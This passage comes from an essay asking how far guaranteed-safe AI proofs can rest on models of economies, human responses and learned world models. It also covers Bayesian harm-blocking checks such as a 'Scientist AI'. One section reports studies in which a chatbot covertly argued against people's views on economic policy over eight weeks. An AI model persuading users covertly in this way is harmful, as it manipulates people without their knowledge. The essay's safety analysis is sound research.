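Recessions are a clearer test because they are large. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 in 1,306 country-years. For private forecasts, it used the average across forecasters.

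| When the forecast was made | Recessions missed by private forecasters | Recessions missed by the IMF |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 72 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 40 |

The record in the first row is worse than it looks, because a forecast of growth gave almost no information about whether a recession was coming. When private forecasters predicted in April that the economy would grow the following year, a recession occurred in 11.4% of cases, compared with 11.7% of all years in the sample. False alarms were rare, with eight in 1,153 years without a recession. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a similar pattern in a longer IMF record: by the spring of the year being forecast, the IMF was projecting 111 downturns, fewer than a quarter of those that happened.

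An and colleagues leave open whether forecasters lack the information or the incentive to predict a recession. They also found that forecasters underestimate booms, which suggests that they underestimate large movements in general.

A safety proof does not have to predict when a recession will start, just as the proof for the tank did not predict when the operator would open the valve. Recessions come about every eight or nine years, so a bank could plan to survive one in any year. To know how deep the recession could be and what its customers would do, the bank would still need the spending rules and parameters of the earlier models.

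Agent-based models simulate many separate households and firms, each with its own rule of behaviour. Researchers have begun to let language models make the decisions instead. Both kinds of simulation can track exactly who pays whom and show how a crisis might spread from one firm to another, but the behaviour is still an assumption in both. When it comes from a language model, an economist also has no short list of constants like the one Hurtado could re-estimate for each period and see drifting.

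### Rules on paper

Institutions run on written rules, which seem better suited to mathematics than tastes are. A loan contract, for example, can be written as a small program in which the borrower owes 1,000 on 1 March and a late payment adds a fee of 20. A theorem prover could show that the lender can never charge the fee twice for the same payment. The proof would be as exact as the balance of water, but it would cover only what people owe. They may pay a different amount, because the borrower may default, the lender may waive the fee to keep a good customer, a court may strike out the fee, or a new law may forbid it.

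The British lockdown shows how large the gap between rules and behaviour can be. Pichler and colleagues made six estimates of how much the lockdown reduced available labour, one of which followed the regulations literally. The government had ordered only a few industries to shut, mainly non-essential shops, restaurants, hotels, and personal and recreational services, so this estimate gave an average reduction of just 3%. Using a list drawn from the rules of Spain, Germany and Italy gave a reduction of 28%. Under the literal reading, every version of the model except the one that treated all inputs as essential predicted a downturn that was 8 to 12 percentage points too mild, because people did more than the law required. Car factories, for example, were allowed to open but produced only 7% of their usual output in April.

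Even the literal reading needed guesswork. Workplace canteens could stay open where staff had no practical alternative, and the researchers turned that condition into a score of 50% for the category that includes canteens. The lockdown also had no clear end date, so they chose 13 May, when the government asked people to return to work.

Officials also use discretion. Economists often describe a central bank by a formula for how far it raises interest rates when inflation goes up. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez estimated the coefficient in that formula for the Federal Reserve at slightly above 1 for most of the 1950s and 1960s, and as high as 6 in one quarter of the early 1980s. A proof that relied on the earlier coefficient would not have applied to the same institution in the early 1980s.

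Some rules are harder to break because a machine enforces them. If a payment system's software rejects any transfer above a limit, a careless or dishonest customer cannot exceed it. Such a rule works like the narrower pipe on the tank, and so do machine-enforced trading halts and withdrawal limits. The guarantee covers only transfers within that system, and people can still move money by other routes or persuade the operator to change the limit.

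### Experiments on parts and on wholes

Several relations in models of economies and institutions are as exact as the balance of water, so the third step of the argument for staying close to physics, that these models have no comparable basis, is too strong. They differ from physical models more in what remains once the exact part is written down, and in how anyone could test that remainder.

| Model | Exact part | Fitted or assumed part | Experiment somebody could run |
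|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | Balance of water | Discharge coefficient | Fill the tank and drain it again |
| Payments | Rows and columns add up to zero | How much households spend | Give a tax rebate to some households, chosen at random |
| Queue | L = λ·W, if the queue is stable | Arrivals and length of stay | Change the staffing on some days |
| Supply chain | Balance of stocks | Recipes and critical inputs | Run one plant without an input |
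| DSGE model | Budgets add up | Tastes, technology and price-setting | Test single parameters on small groups |
| Written rules | What follows from the text | Compliance, discretion and amendment | Try out a rule in a few districts |

The last column is somewhat encouraging, because claims such as the analysts' assumption that a steelworks can do without consultants can be checked. But an experiment on one part of an economy may not carry over to the whole. A rebate for a thousand households does not change prices, so it shows how people spend extra money at today's prices. A rebate for everyone may push prices up, and people may expect higher taxes later to pay for it. The engineer did not have this problem when measuring the outlet with callipers, because its width does not depend on how many other tanks are draining.

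Modelers can usually observe a whole economy go through an event only once. Pichler and colleagues chose not to tune their model to the 2020 data because, with only one lockdown to learn from, they would have been fitting the model to that lockdown's peculiarities.

### Good enough for policy

Many economists would accept most of this and still defend their models. A central bank has to set an interest rate whether or not it has a model that would satisfy an engineer, and without an imperfect model it would often rely on an unstated one. It can also correct its errors, because it meets every few weeks. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez showed that the parameters drift, but they still regard simplifications such as fixed parameters as necessary for progress in economics. They quote the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who wrote that "the concept of structure is relative to the domain of modifications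 anticipated". A parameter can therefore be structural enough to predict the effects of a quarter-point change in interest rates but not the effects of abolishing cash.

McDonald and Shalizi reply that economists need some reason to trust one model's policy advice over another's. They argue that a model with the right causal structure should also forecast well, so poor forecasts leave no basis for that trust. This seems a little hasty, because someone with a correct model of the tank still cannot forecast its level without knowing what the operator will do with the valve, but can predict it once the inflow is known. A fair test of an economic model would be to supply the shocks afterwards and check whether the model predicts the rest, much as the lockdown researchers did.

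How much harm a wrong model does depends on what is wrong with it. Hurtado describes two simulation studies in which economists invented an economy, so they knew how it really worked. In one, by Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi, the central bank's model had the wrong theory of how firms set prices. Its parameters shifted when policy changed, but using it to set policy did relatively little damage. In the other, by Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide, the model replaced many unequal households with one average household, and its predictions about taxes and public spending could be misleading enough to cause important losses. A government can tolerate not knowing which kind of error its model has, provided it watches the results and can reverse a tax change. A proof that an AI system's plan is safe has to rule out the second kind of error before the plan begins.

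## How far human responses can be modelled

Aircraft designers have long had to account for human responses, as economists do with assumptions about households. A pilot helps to keep an aircraft steady, so designers cannot tell from equations for the aircraft alone whether the two together are stable. Engineers measured how pilots respond and, for one narrow kind of task, found a relation about as simple as the equation for the water tank.

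### Pilots who make up for the aircraft

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) describes experiments in which a person uses a stick to correct an error shown on a display, while an unpredictable signal keeps creating new errors. The person moves the stick differently depending on the machine being controlled.

| What the stick sets | Example | How the operator responds |
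|---|---|---|
| The output itself | Speed of a car | Builds up the correction for as long as the error lasts |
| The output's rate of change | Heading of a car at moderate speed | Moves the stick in proportion to the error |
| The output's acceleration | Attitude of a spacecraft with its dampers off | Moves the stick in proportion to how fast the error is changing |

In the second case the stick movements look like a scaled copy of the error, about 0.14 seconds late. The third case is harder, and the delay rises to about 0.4 seconds. Yet the operator and the machine together behave in nearly the same way each time. This regularity is the crossover model:

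Yp(jω) · Yc(jω) ≈ ωc · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Yp is the pilot's response to an error that varies at frequency ω, Yc is the aircraft's response to the stick, and j is the square root of −1. Dividing by jω means adding up the error over time, and the exponential is a delay of τ seconds. In other words,

rate of correction now = ωc × the error τ seconds ago

The crossover frequency ωc, in radians per second, measures how strongly the pilot responds. If ωc is 3 and the nose is 2° too low, a moment later it will be rising at 6° per second. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) limits the model to frequencies around ωc.

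The model probably works because few ways of moving the stick keep the error small, and a trained pilot who wants to keep it small will find one of them.

Because of the delay, a pilot can also respond too strongly. The pilot and aircraft are stable together only if

ωc < π/(2τ)

The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a report by an American expert committee, gives τ as about 0.3 seconds for an aircraft that pilots find excellent, which limits ωc to about 5.2. The report also compares two test configurations that differed almost only in how far the aircraft lagged behind fast stick movements. With an even simpler pilot model, in which stick movement is proportional to error, the limiting frequency was 6.17 for the first configuration and 3.54 for the second. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, test pilots rated the first 2, 2 and 3, and the second 8, 10 and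 8.

By 1974 designers were using pilot models to find likely control problems in new airframes, choose automatic stabilisers, lay out cockpit displays and study landings on aircraft carriers. McRuer and Krendel list several problems that first appeared in flight tests, and report that the analysis identified the cause and led to a solution every time.

### When the pilot's task changes

In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections arrive so late that they add to the motion they are meant to stop. Mild cases are common while pilots are getting used to an aircraft, and letting go of the stick usually ends them. Severe ones can begin without warning.

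One common factor is the top speed of the actuators that move the control surfaces. Suppose a pilot is responding at an ωc of 3.8, below the limit of 5.2. The pilot suddenly needs more precision and moves the stick 10 to 20% further, and the actuators can no longer keep up. In the National Research Council's example, this has the same effect as adding 0.12 seconds to the delay. This lowers the limit to about 3.7, so the aircraft starts to oscillate.

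American test crews met this problem when they tried to refuel an F-14 in flight on a backup control system, which moved the tail surfaces at 10° a second instead of 35°. They knew that slow actuators could cause oscillations, so they approached the tanker in stages. The aircraft handled very well until it was about 5 feet from the refuelling basket. On contact it pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90°. Instruments on a later flight with a similar outcome recorded the pilot's stick movements tripling in the last few seconds. Until then the pilot had been holding position relative to the tanker's fuselage to within feet, but getting the probe into the basket required precision to within inches.

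The stability condition still helps to explain such cases, but ωc is not fixed for the pilot in the way that mass is for the car. McRuer and Krendel state that the model needs at least 5 to 10 seconds of statistically steady behaviour and a machine that does not change. Most non-emergency flying meets this condition, so the model is least reliable in an emergency. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) proposes a pilot model that adjusts during the flight, for aircraft whose controllers also adapt.

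### The missing term in the Millennium Bridge

Unlike pilots, who train for their part in a feedback loop, pedestrians usually don't know they are in one. London's Millennium Bridge opened on 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 people on it at a time. It swayed sideways so much that people held on to the railings, and it closed two days later. In Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, report that the vertical movement matched the design predictions. The structural mechanics was sound, but it left out how people push on a deck that moves sideways beneath them. A few earlier publications had described this effect, but none had measured the force.

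Arup had people walk on moving surfaces in two university laboratories and then on the bridge itself, starting with 100 people in July 2000. The average sideways force from each walker turned out to be proportional to the deck's sideways velocity V, with a constant k. For N walkers the equation of motion becomes

M · dV/dt = −S·x − C·V + N·k·V

where M is the moving mass, x the sideways displacement, S the stiffness and C the damping, which drains energy from the sway. The last term is the missing one. It cancels part of the damping, and once N exceeds C/k, any small sway grows.

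Belykh, Jeter and Belykh (2016), in *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge*, put the critical number of walkers at about 165. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, simulate the bridge with a mass of 113,000 kg and a damping of 29,251 newtons per metre per second. Together these figures imply a k of about 177. With 150 walkers, 9% of the damping remains and the sway dies away, but with 180 the sway doubles about once a minute until people can no longer walk normally.

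A trial with 150 people would therefore have found nothing wrong. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith warn that a bridge's good behaviour under smaller crowds does not show how it will behave above the critical number. The F-14 crews were misled in the same way when they approached the tanker in stages.

Arup dealt with the problem by adding 37 fluid dampers to the bridge. Its engineers designed for two people per square metre, compared with a peak of 1.3 to 1.5 on opening day. Above about 1.8 people per square metre, the crowd's total push falls because people don't have room to walk properly, so the design covers the worst density whatever people choose to do.

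### Why walkers push the bridge

Researchers still disagree about how pedestrians make a bridge sway. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) modelled pedestrians who fall into step with the sway and so amplify it, much as Arup had described. In 2016 Belykh and colleagues agreed that large swaying required walkers to lock into step, but doubted that this started the swaying. By 2021 Belykh and colleagues were arguing that walking in step results from the sway.

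Their explanation involves two walkers whose steps mirror each other. On a still deck, their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck moves left during the step, one walker's leg leans further over and pushes harder, while the other's pushes less. The net push is in the direction the deck is already moving. In one of their three simulations, the bridge became unstable even though the walkers could not change the timing of their steps. Reports from almost 30 bridges contain little evidence of people walking in step. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol swayed in two patterns at once, and neither matched the crowd's average walking frequency. The older explanation still appears in the literature, for example in *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations*.

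The dispute makes little practical difference for the Millennium Bridge, because Arup measured the force there and the dampers work under either explanation, but it matters for other bridges. If a bridge can become unstable only when people fall into step with it, one that sways 0.4 times a second looks safe, since few people would slow their steps by a factor of 2.5 to match it. Under the newer explanation, it could still become unstable. An engineer can therefore use a measured human response without understanding it, but only under conditions close to those of the measurement. Even under the newer theory, k is uncertain, because some ways of keeping one's balance take energy out of the sway and nobody knows how common each way is in a crowd.

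### Four seconds in a cockpit

Walking and tracking are continuous, so engineers can collect long records of both. A crew may face a particular emergency only once.

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It used a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the airflow, so one false reading could trigger it in normal flight. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that the crew would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within about four seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed after such false readings, killing 346 people.

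The mechanical part of the assessment is simple. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27° a second, by up to 2.5° at a time. If the crew stopped it after four seconds, the tail would have moved about 1.1°, and after ten seconds it would have moved the full 2.5°. If the pilots corrected the tail's position without switching the system off, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

The assumption about the crew was much weaker. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail movement alone, without the false sensor reading that would cause it. In the accidents, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews faced several apparent problems at once. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to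 respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

The day before the first crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. A model of the average crew would not have distinguished between these two flights, and a safety case has to cover the slower crew. The National Research Council wrote in 1997 that most severe oscillation events blamed on pilot error happen because the interaction with the aircraft misleads the pilot.

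Boeing's redesign of MCAS depends less on pilots reacting quickly. The system now compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot move the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column.

### Six outcomes at age 15

Engineers modelling a pilot or a walker could at least name the quantity that mattered, such as a delay or a force, but most of what people do over several years cannot be described so briefly.

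In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes. They gave entrants almost 13,000 variables, covering birth to age 9, from a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child. Entrants had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The results, published in 2020, covered 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

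Compared with predicting the average for every family, the best entries reduced squared error by about 20% for grades and material hardship, and by about 5% for the other four outcomes. A 20% reduction in squared error reduces the typical error by only about 11%. A simple regression on four variables did almost as well as the best entries. The teams' predictions were also much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so the difficulty came more from the families or the data than from the choice of method.

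Totals are easier to predict than individual cases. If 6% of families are evicted each year, independently of one another, then in a group of 1,000 the number will be between about 45 and 75 in 19 years out of 20. A city can plan emergency housing from that range without knowing which families will need it. But a recession or a new tenancy law affects many families at once, so evictions are no longer independent and the 6% rate may change.

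### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers use language models to simulate people. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on records of psychology experiments to predict each participant's next choice. Park and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with a person and asked it to answer surveys as that person would. Peng and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to forecast the results of experiments.

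| Study | Sample | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binz and colleagues | About 60,000 participants in 160 experiments | Probability given to the actual next choice of people left out of the training | About 14% higher than specialised psychological models |
| Park and colleagues | 1,052 Americans | Agreement with a person's survey answers, divided by the person's own consistency two weeks later | 0.85 |
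| Peng and colleagues | 19 studies with 164 outcomes | Correlation between people's answers and their twins' | About 0.2 |
| Hewitt and colleagues | 70 American survey experiments with 476 effects | Correlation between forecast and measured effects | 0.85 |

Much of the gap between the scores for the interviewed people and the digital twins may come from the different measures used. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes agrees with 90% of them without capturing any differences between them. In the interview study, a model given only a person's demographic details scored about 0.71. The correlation between people and their twins measures only how well the twins capture differences between people, and at 0.2 it is low. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, which is a serious flaw for safety work because unusual responses often cause the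 harm.

GPT-4 accurately forecast the experiments' average results over many participants. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.90, for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained, so GPT-4 was not simply remembering the results. But these were survey experiments, in which people read something and answered questions, and a model that forecasts questionnaire answers well may not forecast what people do with their savings.

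Critics of Centaur have tested it outside its training conditions. Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues found that the model predicted single choices well, but that its behaviour diverged systematically from that of humans when it generated whole sequences of choices by itself. The black-box model of the two tanks had the same weakness. Newer language models may well score higher on all these tests, but their scores would still measure average performance on the kinds of question researchers had tried.

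### Being persuaded by an AI system

People also respond to the AI systems that talk to them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Records of how far people have persuaded one another are therefore not a safe upper limit on how far an AI system could persuade them.

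But more contact with a chatbot does not always mean more influence. In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) had a chatbot quietly argue against some participants' view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, those participants' opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

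Measuring only the open conversation would have led to a large overestimate of the covert campaign's effect. Underestimating an effect would be more dangerous. Both figures are averages, so a shift of 1 point could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in twenty moved by 20 points. A specification that forbids large changes in any one person's views would rule out only the second case.

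### Whether a safety model must include minds

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a world model used as a safety check has to cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. A model based on physical laws may be enough to stop a robot from knocking something over, but many objections to a safety case concern people. For example, a neural network inside a computer game is safe only if the players do not become addicted or behave harmfully.

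Worden is pessimistic about building such a model. In Worden's view, theories of social life, unlike most theories in natural science, do not have clear limits, explain a lot of data with few assumptions, or make predictions well. A check on a chatbot would need to predict what the user will think of a reply, which people often get wrong.

This contrast is overstated for the narrow cases. The crossover model has a known frequency range and two main constants, is based on many experiments, and predicts which aircraft pilots will struggle to control. Worden's description fits life outcomes and open conversation much better.

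Worden's fallback is to use broad probability distributions and accept that the check will block more actions. Suppose a plan may go ahead only if the chance of serious harm is below one in a thousand. Under one theory of how people will react, the chance is one in ten thousand, and under another it is one in twenty. The plan fails the check if the second theory gets as little as 2% of the weight. With several rival theories of human behaviour, it would be hard to keep the weight of every pessimistic one below that level, so the check could block many plans.

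Whether a model needs to include minds depends on the specification. A limit on how hard a robot arm pushes does not require modelling minds, but a guarantee that no user is harmed by following the system's advice does. Worden is right about the second kind of claim, which many proposed uses of advanced AI involve.

### What a proof can take from a model of people

In a proof, a model of human behaviour works best as an explicit assumption. The proof then shows what follows if people behave as the model assumes, and someone has to estimate how often they do.

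| Case | What a proof can certify | What somebody has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot following a target | The loop is stable if ωc stays below π/(2τ) | How strongly pilots respond when the task becomes harder |
| Crowd on a bridge | Sway dies away with fewer than C/k walkers | The value of k for other bridges and crowds |
| Crew facing a false MCAS activation | The tail moves by at most 1.1° if the crew stops it within four seconds | The share of crews that do so |
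| Chatbot discussing politics | The software sends a user at most ten messages a day | How far ten messages can change someone's mind |

Estimates of this kind can be good, but as with the car brake, confirming a low failure rate takes many tests. To be 95% confident that fewer than one crew in a thousand will respond too slowly, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 randomly chosen crews without a failure, and the result would apply only to the combination of alarms those crews faced. Simulated crews would cost far less, but if they varied as little as the digital twins did, the sample would miss the slowest responses.

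## Whether learned models can do without built-in laws

For most of the models so far, somebody wrote down a law, an accounting rule or a measured response before fitting the constants. A developer could instead train a neural network on enough recordings to learn whatever regularities they contain. If this worked as well as first principles, the lack of known laws for economies and institutions would matter much less. The clearest tests come from cases where the true law is known, because researchers can compare it with what a network has learned.

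### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones, using ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. For solar systems outside the training data, the predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999).

Newton's law makes the force on a planet proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network used anything similar, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output forces. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its outputs. The search returned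 a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time for a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest an explanation. A network trained on game transcripts often got the pieces wrong when reconstructing the board, yet the wrong board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had kept what it needed to predict moves. A safety proof may need more information, because it can depend on forces or energies that never affected the training score.

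*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, added noise during training to stop small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then looked for physical quantities in the network's internal activity.

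| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the gravitational force | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| R² for the shape of the ellipse | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| Error in long predictions | Higher | Lower |

Given 100 positions, the network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, but given only two, it computed a force very close to Newton's. The ellipse-fitting network predicted better, so a developer who chose by prediction score would pick the one with the less accurate force. But an ellipse describes an orbit only while nothing disturbs it. After a spacecraft fires its engine, the old ellipse no longer predicts its path, while the law of gravity still applies.

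Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network will cope better with unfamiliar situations. Their success depended on knowing some physics. Limiting the network to two positions builds in the fact that a planet's current position and velocity determine where it goes next. They also found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it, whereas nobody knows what to look for inside a network trained on an economy.

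### Falling balls and swinging lamps

Video generators have a harder task because they must work out positions and speeds from pixels. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained networks from scratch on simulated videos of balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell. Each network received the first three frames and generated the rest. For balls moving at constant speed, with sizes and speeds within the training range, a large network's velocity error was 0.012 in the simulator's units, just above the 0.010 error from measuring the videos. With sizes and speeds outside that range, the error was 0.427.

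More data did not reliably reduce errors outside the training range. A medium-sized network's error there was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million. The networks sometimes seemed to copy training examples. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a network could make a slow ball reverse direction for no physical reason, apparently because the nearest training example moved the other way. The networks did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. When Kang and colleagues increased the number of combinations in the training data from 6 to 60, the share of implausible videos fell from 67% to 10%.

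More recent results are better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, took six generators already trained on ordinary video and adapted each with 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training did not reward them for obeying an equation. A real pendulum takes 7.1% longer over a swing of 60 degrees than over one of 10 degrees. The departure from simple pendulum motion that causes this made up only 0.74% of the motion in the training clips, measured by squared displacement. Still, when given two seconds of true swinging to continue, five of the six generators reproduced this longer period. The most accurate one, Wan, also gave roughly the right period for lamps shorter and longer than any in the training data.

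Copying the nearest example would not produce those periods. Li and colleagues also trained two networks on the same clips without a pretrained generator. These networks fitted familiar cases about twice as closely as Wan did. However, they extended the pattern to new lengths in fewer than 20 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. Kang's networks may therefore have failed partly because they had never trained on more varied video.

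The adapted generators still made errors that matter for safety. Given a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, the generator Hunyuan left it motionless in mid-air. Three others produced swings that mostly grew, although nothing was pushing the lamp. That growth violates the energy bound that held for the car whatever its friction coefficient. A network with a built-in energy balance, like the port-Hamiltonian ones, cannot make that mistake. In another experiment, a rocking block that hit the floor lost only 31% of the speed it should have lost. Impacts are brief, so errors during them add little to the average error, but many safety specifications are about collisions.

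The adaptation was also essential, because before it none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators without such adaptation, including the same versions of Wan and Hunyuan, on 40 simple experiments. The best scored 57.76 out of 100 overall, and Wan scored 35.66. All eight scored above 93 for levelling the water in connected vessels. The average for free fall was 26.61, even though every free-fall video had passed an automatic check for visual consistency. Animations that Gao and colleagues computed from the correct laws scored 97.53 on the physical measurements, so faulty measurement is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

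In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three video generators for specific physical conditions, for example by setting a scene on the Moon or Jupiter. In two of them, the physical constant in the video depended on the random seed, the number that starts the generation, and hardly at all on the request. The test scenes were simple drawings, unlike most of the video these generators were trained on. Still, anyone who used such a simulator to check a plan would be testing it under a random strength of gravity. Averaging over many videos would hide this, because each video looks regular.

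### Weather beyond the record

Weather is the strongest case for learned models. Forecasters have decades of measurements from the whole planet, and the weather does not react to the forecast. Within a few years, learned models have come to match or beat the leading physics-based systems on standard scores, according to *Beyond the record* (2026). But those scores are mostly averages, and the events that matter most for safety are rare. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of air, and these equations apply in the same way when the weather breaks a record. It was less clear how a learned model would behave in conditions beyond any in its training data.

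*Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a learned model can forecast storms stronger than those in its training data. Sun and colleagues trained two versions of the model FourCastNet, one on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and one on the same data without cyclones of categories 3 to 5. The two were about equally accurate for global weather, but the version trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues compared several learned models with the main European physics-based forecast on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based forecast was consistently better, and the learned models tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be.

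The latest results favor learned models instead. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, examined learned models that give probabilities instead of a single forecast. For extreme heat over land, these models clearly beat the European centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, in every region and at every forecast range in the study. They also missed fewer records.

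Wessel and colleagues attribute many of the earlier failures to comparing single forecasts of different quantities. Suppose there is a 70% chance of 38°C tomorrow and a 30% chance of 44°C. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average, 39.8°C. If the record is 42°C, this forecast seems to miss the risk of record heat, although the average already accounts for the 30% chance of 44°C. A probabilistic model reports that chance. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reached a similarly favourable result for 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than worldwide.

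These findings are consistent with the experiment with missing cyclones. A record temperature in one city may be ordinary in another, so a learned model can often draw on data from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found some evidence of this when they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin and the model could still forecast strong storms there with some skill. But a guarantee must also cover events unlike any in the record, and an AI system's own actions could cause such events. The version of FourCastNet trained without any strong cyclones had normal average accuracy, which did not reveal its weakness.

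Small probabilities also need checking. If a forecaster gives a record a one-in-a-thousand chance on 10,000 occasions, about ten records should follow. Weather services can make this comparison because they forecast for thousands of places every day. A bank checking a one-in-a-thousand chance of a run has far fewer comparable cases.

However, the physics-based ensemble missed more heat records than the learned models did, which counts against the idea that built-in equations always make a model more reliable. A good forecast from either kind of model is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model will stay accurate under new conditions.

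### Keeping every plausible theory

A single learned model may be confidently wrong, so a safety check could consult many models. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, has developed this idea with several groups of colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, proposes a "Scientist AI", which has no goals in the world and only generates theories to explain data and answers questions with probabilities. Developers could use it to block any action by another AI system that has too high a probability of harm.

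In Bayes' rule, each theory starts with a weight, called its prior. As data arrive, the rule multiplies each weight by the probability of those data under that theory, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The updated weights are called the posterior. If the observations are independent and the theories make different predictions, the true theory's weight approaches 100% in the long run.

An AI system's observations are not independent, because they depend on what it did before. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a weaker result that still holds in this case. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every moment,

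weight of the true theory ≥ δ × its prior

The true theory loses weight only when its rivals together predict the data better. This can happen for a while by chance, but the probability that they ever outpredict the true theory by 100 to 1 is at most 1 in 100.

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 10% and δ is 1%. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, its weight never falls below 0.1%. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the check calculates the probability of harm under every theory that still has a weight of at least 0.1% and takes the highest result. If that is below the limit, the action can go ahead.

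The remaining 1% is the chance that the guarantee itself fails. To reduce it to one in a million, the check must include every theory with a weight of at least one in ten million. Checking more theories makes it more likely that one of them will predict a disaster and block a harmless action.

The result also requires computing the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact calculation is usually infeasible, and suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights, with the estimates improving as training continues. But the estimates always have some error, which the bound does not cover. A network trained on ordinary situations might estimate the weights badly in a new one.

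### When the true theory is missing

Most importantly, the true theory has to be among the candidates, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among them even if none is true.

In the water tank example, suppose each theory is a value of the discharge coefficient C between 0.57 and 0.63, and debris then reduces the true value to 0.5. The level rises faster than expected, so the weight concentrates on 0.57, the closest candidate. Under that theory the level settles at 1.41 m with the valve fully open, so the check passes, but the tank overflows its 1.5 m walls.

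An engineer can fix this by extending the list to include every value of C down to zero. The outflow is the only unknown in the water balance, so this range covers every degree of blockage. The list need not contain the exact value either, because a guarantee only needs a theory that does not understate the harm. A theory with C at 0.49 predicts a slightly higher level than the real tank reaches, so a check based on it errs on the side of caution.

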